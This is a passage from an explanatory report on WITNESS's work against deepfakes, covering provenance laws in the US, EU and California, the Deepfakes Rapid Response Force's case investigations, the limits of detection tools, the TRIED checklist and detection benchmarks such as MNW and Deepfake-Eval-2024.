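His requests to the House overlapped with those to the Senate, but he now put a law against non-consensual sexual deepfakes first. This priority better matched the harm deepfakes were already doing. He again asked for provenance that protects privacy, research on detection and a general privacy law. He also wanted to spread responsibility among the companies that build AI models, those that turn them into apps and the platforms that distribute the results.

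That last proposal is hardest to apply to open-source models. Gregory cited an estimate that people had made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories. A user who runs such a model can sometimes remove its watermark by deleting one line of code. He pointed to Meta's research on building the watermark into the model itself, which makes it harder to remove. Labelling rules are therefore likely to work better on mainstream services than against people who are determined to deceive.

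Congress acted on his first request. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made images, without their consent. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Many victims and campaigners had demanded such a law, so Gregory's testimony was at most a small part of the reason. He had less success with provenance. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for government work on labelling and authentication, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By the end of 2025, Congress had passed neither a general labelling requirement nor a comprehensive privacy law.

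### Rules in Europe and the states

The European Union went further with its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Article 50 requires companies that supply generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. It also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose it, though the duty is lighter for obvious art and satire. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission began work on a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling to help companies comply.

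Article 50 follows the distinction Gregory drew in Washington, since it requires AI output to be marked but not ordinary camera footage. However, it does little about the break in the provenance chain at the platform, because the marking duty applies to the companies that supply the AI.

California has tried to deal with that break. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers of generative AI to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that reads it. The tool must not reveal personal provenance data, which is close to Gregory's rule about "how" and "who". An October 2025 amendment requires large platforms, from 2027, to show users the provenance data they find and bars them from knowingly removing it. The amendment also covers makers of new cameras and phones from 2028. An important question for WITNESS is whether these devices will record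 provenance data by default, because a person filming the police would then have to remember to switch it off.

New York legislators introduced the Stop Deepfakes Act in 2025, which proposed provenance duties for AI companies and platforms. Like California's law, it would address the removal of provenance data, which left viewers of the protest photograph with no record to check.

Laws of this kind can't supply provenance data for a file that never had any. In March 2025 WITNESS warned that a significant portion of online content will always lack traceable provenance. This includes older footage and much of what people film on cheap phones or strip of identifying data for their own safety. When someone calls such a video a deepfake, an investigator has to work from the pixels, the sound and any eyewitness accounts.

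## Checking suspected deepfakes, 2023 to 2026

WITNESS set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force to narrow the detection equity gap. The force gives newsrooms and rights groups free help from specialists at universities and detection companies. Its cases are now WITNESS's main evidence about where AI detection tools fail.

### How the Force handles a case

Newsrooms apply through an online form. According to *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, the Force mostly helps fact-checkers and local journalists who have few detection tools. It is less likely to take a request from *The New York Times*, which has its own investigators. It looks for clips that could do serious harm. WITNESS says in its *Expression of interest*, a form for prospective members, that the Force takes on some of the most difficult cases.

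In 2024 the Force had 15 teams with about 40 experts. Some specialize in audio, images or video, and others contribute local knowledge, so the choice of team presumably depends on the file. Experts can decline a case, and some have done so when the file's quality was too low.

The teams work independently. They run their own detection models, then look or listen for signs that the software has made a mistake. They may compare a suspicious voice recording with verified speech by the supposed speaker. One team also made an AI clone of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure's voice to compare with a leaked recording said to be of him.

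WITNESS explains the experts' findings in plain language to whoever sent the file, including what may have weakened the result. If the teams disagree, it tries to explain why. In *Our Work on AI*, WITNESS promises "timely" analysis but doesn't commit to a number of hours or days.

It also does not give a running total of cases. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione et al., 2025) lists examples from the Force with case numbers as high as 085. If the numbering is consecutive, the Force had handled roughly 85 cases by July 2025, or about three a month.

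### The leaked recordings from Tamil Nadu

In April 2023, K. Annamalai, leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, released a noisy 26-second recording in which the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, appeared to accuse members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the recording "machine-generated" and pointed to AI-made songs imitating Drake and The Weeknd as proof that voices were easy to fake. On 25 April, Annamalai released a much clearer 56-second clip in which the minister seemed to disparage his party and praise the BJP. Thiagarajan blamed a "blackmail gang".

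For its 2023 article *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes*, the news site Rest of World sent both clips to the Force, which arranged three independent tests.

At DeepMedia, a detection company, people evaluated the clips before running the company's software. The software rated the longer clip authentic with 87% confidence, but its result for the shorter one was inconclusive because of noise. DeepMedia's chief executive, Rijul Gupta, said current text-to-speech systems would struggle to produce English in that southern Indian accent so well.

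Luisa Verdoliva's team at the University of Naples Federico II collected 50 minutes of clean audio from three of Thiagarajan's speeches on YouTube and measured how much the voice in each clip differed from his. The longer clip stayed close enough to count as a match throughout. The shorter clip matched at the start and then diverged, though the researchers warned that noise could be the reason.

Reality Defender, another detection company, called the shorter clip "very likely fake". Several words were missing, as if voice-conversion software had failed to pronounce them. The company thought the longer clip was probably real because of its broken sentences, filler words and changes of emotion.

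All three teams judged the 56-second clip to be real, but they disagreed about the 26-second one. Rest of World published both results and each team's reasons. The agreement on the longer clip is fairly strong evidence that it was real, since the teams used different methods and the recording was clear. It undercut Thiagarajan's claim that the BJP was releasing fabricated audio, but it could not show that the shorter clip was also real. The tests also could not establish who made the recordings or what Thiagarajan said before and after them.

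DeepMedia's 87% is a score from its own software. It can be read as an 87% chance that the clip is real only if the company has checked such scores against many similar recordings. Gupta's point about the accent would no longer hold once voice generators could imitate it.

### How checks go wrong

Ordinary editing can look like AI manipulation. In a legal case against protesters in Georgia, a detection tool flagged a video that one side had presented as evidence. Someone had blurred parts of the picture and drawn a red circle around an important detail (Wojciak and anlen, 2025, *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*). The Force's experts recognized this as normal editing. Their correction presumably helped the case against the protesters, so accurate checking won't always favor the people WITNESS usually supports.

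In June 2025 the Force received a clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran. Someone had filmed security-camera footage as it played on a monitor. Filming a screen obscures the fine pixel traces that detectors use.

Many detectors would have struggled even with the original because they analyze faces, which makes sense for catching fake videos of politicians but is little use for footage of explosions or fires. Forensic teams ran into this problem with a manipulated video of the bombing of Tehran's Evin prison, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Detection Was Built for Faces*. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) compared 19 detectors for face swaps and similar fakes and found that every one depended on finding and tracking a face.

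Some languages are harder for both software and people to check. The Force's experts reported that tools were less accurate in Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic because the training data lacked them. In Cambodia, some tools could not analyze a leaked recording in which a former prime minister allegedly ordered an assassination. According to anlen (2024), the available teams could not analyze a supposed conversation between Sudan's army commander and his chief of staff because they could not process Arabic. Experts who don't speak the language have to rely on the tool's score and can't tell when it is wrong. By contrast, a native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm a recording of Evo Morales, Bolivia's former president, from its rhythm and grammar.

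When the Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate called a video of his own speech a deepfake, the Force's experts confirmed that the video was authentic but found it hard to supply evidence. Proving that a video is genuine is harder than exposing a fake, because a visible flaw can reveal a fake, but a detection tool that finds nothing wrong may only be unable to detect the latest method of faking.

In June 2025, anlen argued that AI could hardly fake a crowd scene filmed from several angles. That argument gets weaker as video generators improve, but separate recordings by people who were there will remain good evidence for much longer.

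### What the 36% figure means

According to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, detection tools gave no reliable result in 36% of all the cases the Force analyzed in about its first two years, from March 2023 to spring 2025. WITNESS published percentages but not the number of cases. If there were about 80, the tools gave no reliable result in roughly 30.

Audio made up 64% of the cases, video 31% and images 5%. Partners in Africa sent 30%, those in Asia and Europe 28% each, and those in Latin America 14%. The experts' most common complaint, in 39% of cases, was low quality or heavy compression. In a third of cases they also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracking related accounts.

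Newsrooms send the Force files that they can't settle themselves, so the 36% is not a general error rate. A newsroom might check 1,000 clips, resolve 980 and submit the other 20. If the Force's tools failed on seven of those, they would have failed on 35% of the submitted clips but less than 1% of all 1,000. But a journalist using free tools on the same 20 clips would probably do worse than the Force, whose experts have some of the best software available.

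The figure also combines inconclusive results with misleading ones. A journalist can keep investigating after an inconclusive result, but may publish a confident wrong answer.

The 36% figure supports the worrying claim that even specialists often get no reliable answer from their tools on disputed files. It doesn't measure the detection equity gap, which would require comparing failure rates for similar files from richer and poorer newsrooms, or in well-served and neglected languages. WITNESS's individual cases make the gap very plausible, especially for language, but they don't show how large it is.

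### The TRIED checklist

WITNESS used what it learned from these cases to write a checklist for developers, which anlen and Wojciak (2025), in *TRIED*, set out in full. As anlen and Wojciak explained in a 2026 conference paper, they examined the Force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and interviewed both its experts and the fact-checkers it had helped. TRIED has six parts:

- **Real-world conditions.** A tool should work on the noisy, compressed files that people actually share. One video supposedly showed the Philippine president snorting cocaine, but its quality was too poor for the tools.
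- **Explanation.** Users need to know what a result means and when to distrust it. Fact-checkers often told WITNESS that they had trouble interpreting confidence scores.
- **Access.** The intended users should be able to afford the tool and operate it, preferably offline too. One fact-checker ruled out a voice-recognition tool because it required programming in Python.
- **Fairness.** Developers should train and test the tool on people, languages and settings from around the world. In one Ghanaian case, the combination of darker skin and heavy compression hindered detection.
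- **Durability.** Developers should keep updating a tool as generators improve, and withdraw it once they stop.
- **Fit with other verification.** A result should be useful to someone who is also interviewing witnesses or studying satellite images.

Some of these aims conflict. Detailed information about a detector's training data helps journalists judge its results, but it can also help forgers evade the detector. Collecting more faces from neglected groups may make a tool fairer, but it also creates a database that police could use for surveillance. The checklist acknowledges both problems and recommends publishing only general information about how a detector works.

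Developers score themselves, with three points for a "yes", two for a "to do" with a reason, and one for a "no" with a reason, up to a total of 177. A company that answered "no" to everything and explained each answer would get about a third of the points.

The TRIED benchmark assesses how carefully a company designed, tested and maintains its product. Unlike a usual benchmark, it has no test with known answers and yields no accuracy score, so a conscientious developer could do well on it with a detector that misses most new fakes. It is still useful to a newsroom choosing software, because an accuracy figure doesn't show whether the tool supports Khmer or when the company last updated it.

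WITNESS's *Response to NIST's AI Standards "Zero Drafts" Pilot Project* (2025) urged the US standards agency to adopt frameworks like TRIED. If a regulator or a large buyer required the checklist, developers would have a much stronger reason to complete it honestly, particularly if someone else checked their answers.

### Testing detectors against known answers

WITNESS also helped build a conventional test, the Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS (MNW) dataset of more than 50,000 items. Its creators wanted a modest number of samples from as many AI generators as possible, rather than millions from a few. The July 2025 version has 250 images from each of 43 image generators and 10 videos from each of 27 video generators.

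For the audio, the researchers made 250 clips with each of 40 voice-generation methods. They then altered copies of every clip by adding artificial noise, adding background sound or changing the speed, which brought the total to 40,000 clips. WITNESS contributed real cases from the Force, which experts had labeled "likely-manipulated", "likely-authentic" or, if they could not reach a conclusion, "inconsistent".

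The dataset tests whether a detector recognizes new generators, but it is a poor measure of false alarms. All the items the researchers generated are fake, so a detector that labeled everything fake would get them all right. Users need to add many genuine files. The audio scripts also come from an English-language collection, so the 40,000 clips do little to test detectors on the languages that the Force had trouble with.

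Roca and colleagues released the data without ranking detectors. They prohibited training on it but could not enforce the ban, so they advised buyers not to use the data to judge commercial tools. A journal version followed in March 2026, and Microsoft lists the latest update as spring 2026.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides scores on files that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, collected mostly through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages, though almost 79% is in English. A team of seven labeled the files as real or fake by tracing original sources and looking for signs of AI, and excluded any it could not classify.

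The researchers measured performance mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The leading open-source detectors scored close to 1 on older academic tests. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, their AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, and no open-source model scored above 0.58, which is only slightly better than guessing.

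Training the open-source models on part of the new collection improved them, and commercial tools also did better. None of them matched human forensic analysts. The researchers estimated that analysts are at least 90% accurate based on how often their labelers agreed, which is a generous estimate because labelers can agree on a wrong answer.

Deepfake-Eval-2024 probably overstates how well the tools work, for two reasons. The researchers removed images and videos without realistic faces, which would exclude much of the footage from Tehran. They also left any file a detector could not process out of that detector's score, although a tool that returns no result has failed a journalist on deadline.

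Other tests of real and recent fakes, run by researchers outside WITNESS, give good support to its claim that laboratory scores exaggerate what detection tools can do in practice. *Fit for Purpose?*, an October 2025 study of political deepfakes, found that paid tools were better at telling real from fake but often missed many fakes. *The DeepSpeak Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, June 2026) reported that leading detectors failed on its new collection of deepfakes unless developers retrained them.

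### Can experts keep up?

Floods and mudslides struck Nepal on 26 August 2026 and killed at least 616 people, according to *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (Borkotoky, 2026). False footage spread while rescuers were still working. In *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage*, the Australian fact-checker Atkinson found that some clips were AI-made and others showed floods in different countries. A perfect AI detector would have passed the old footage from other countries as genuine. The reverse video search that participants requested at WITNESS's first deepfake meeting in 2018 would have been more useful. WITNESS published its own report on the floods in September.

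About 40 volunteers handling a few cases a month can't check all the clips from a disaster. Demand for their time is also growing for reasons other than the number of convincing fakes. Fact-checkers asked the Force for a detailed analysis of an obviously manipulated video of Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, because they wanted evidence to show their readers. False claims that real footage is AI-made lead to the most difficult checks, and in December 2025 Wojciak and anlen wrote that such claims were rising even faster than AI manipulation itself.

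WITNESS proposes improving the tools that local journalists use and keeping human experts to interpret the results. It wants detectors that can handle screen recordings, poor audio and scenes without faces, and public money to maintain them and train people to use them. The Force's cases already help improve detectors. For example, some of its teams updated their models to cope with background sound after noisy recordings arrived from Sudan, India and Nigeria.

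Some evidence supports combining people and software. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors, partly on phone videos of everyday activities. The people did better than the software, and combining the two improved detection. Earlier research found that people did no better than chance, so people's advantage probably depends on the type of video. But the result suggests that training many more local fact-checkers could achieve more than adding a few forensic specialists.

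Platforms have to deal with most of the fakes that experts never see. In May 2026 WITNESS sent a comment on a Hungarian election video to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what to remove. WITNESS also ran a service for the 2026 Brazilian election.

Human review is also limited by what experts are willing to watch. A rights group once sent the Force footage so graphic that some experts chose not to watch it and relied on their tools alone. In that case, several tools gave the same result.
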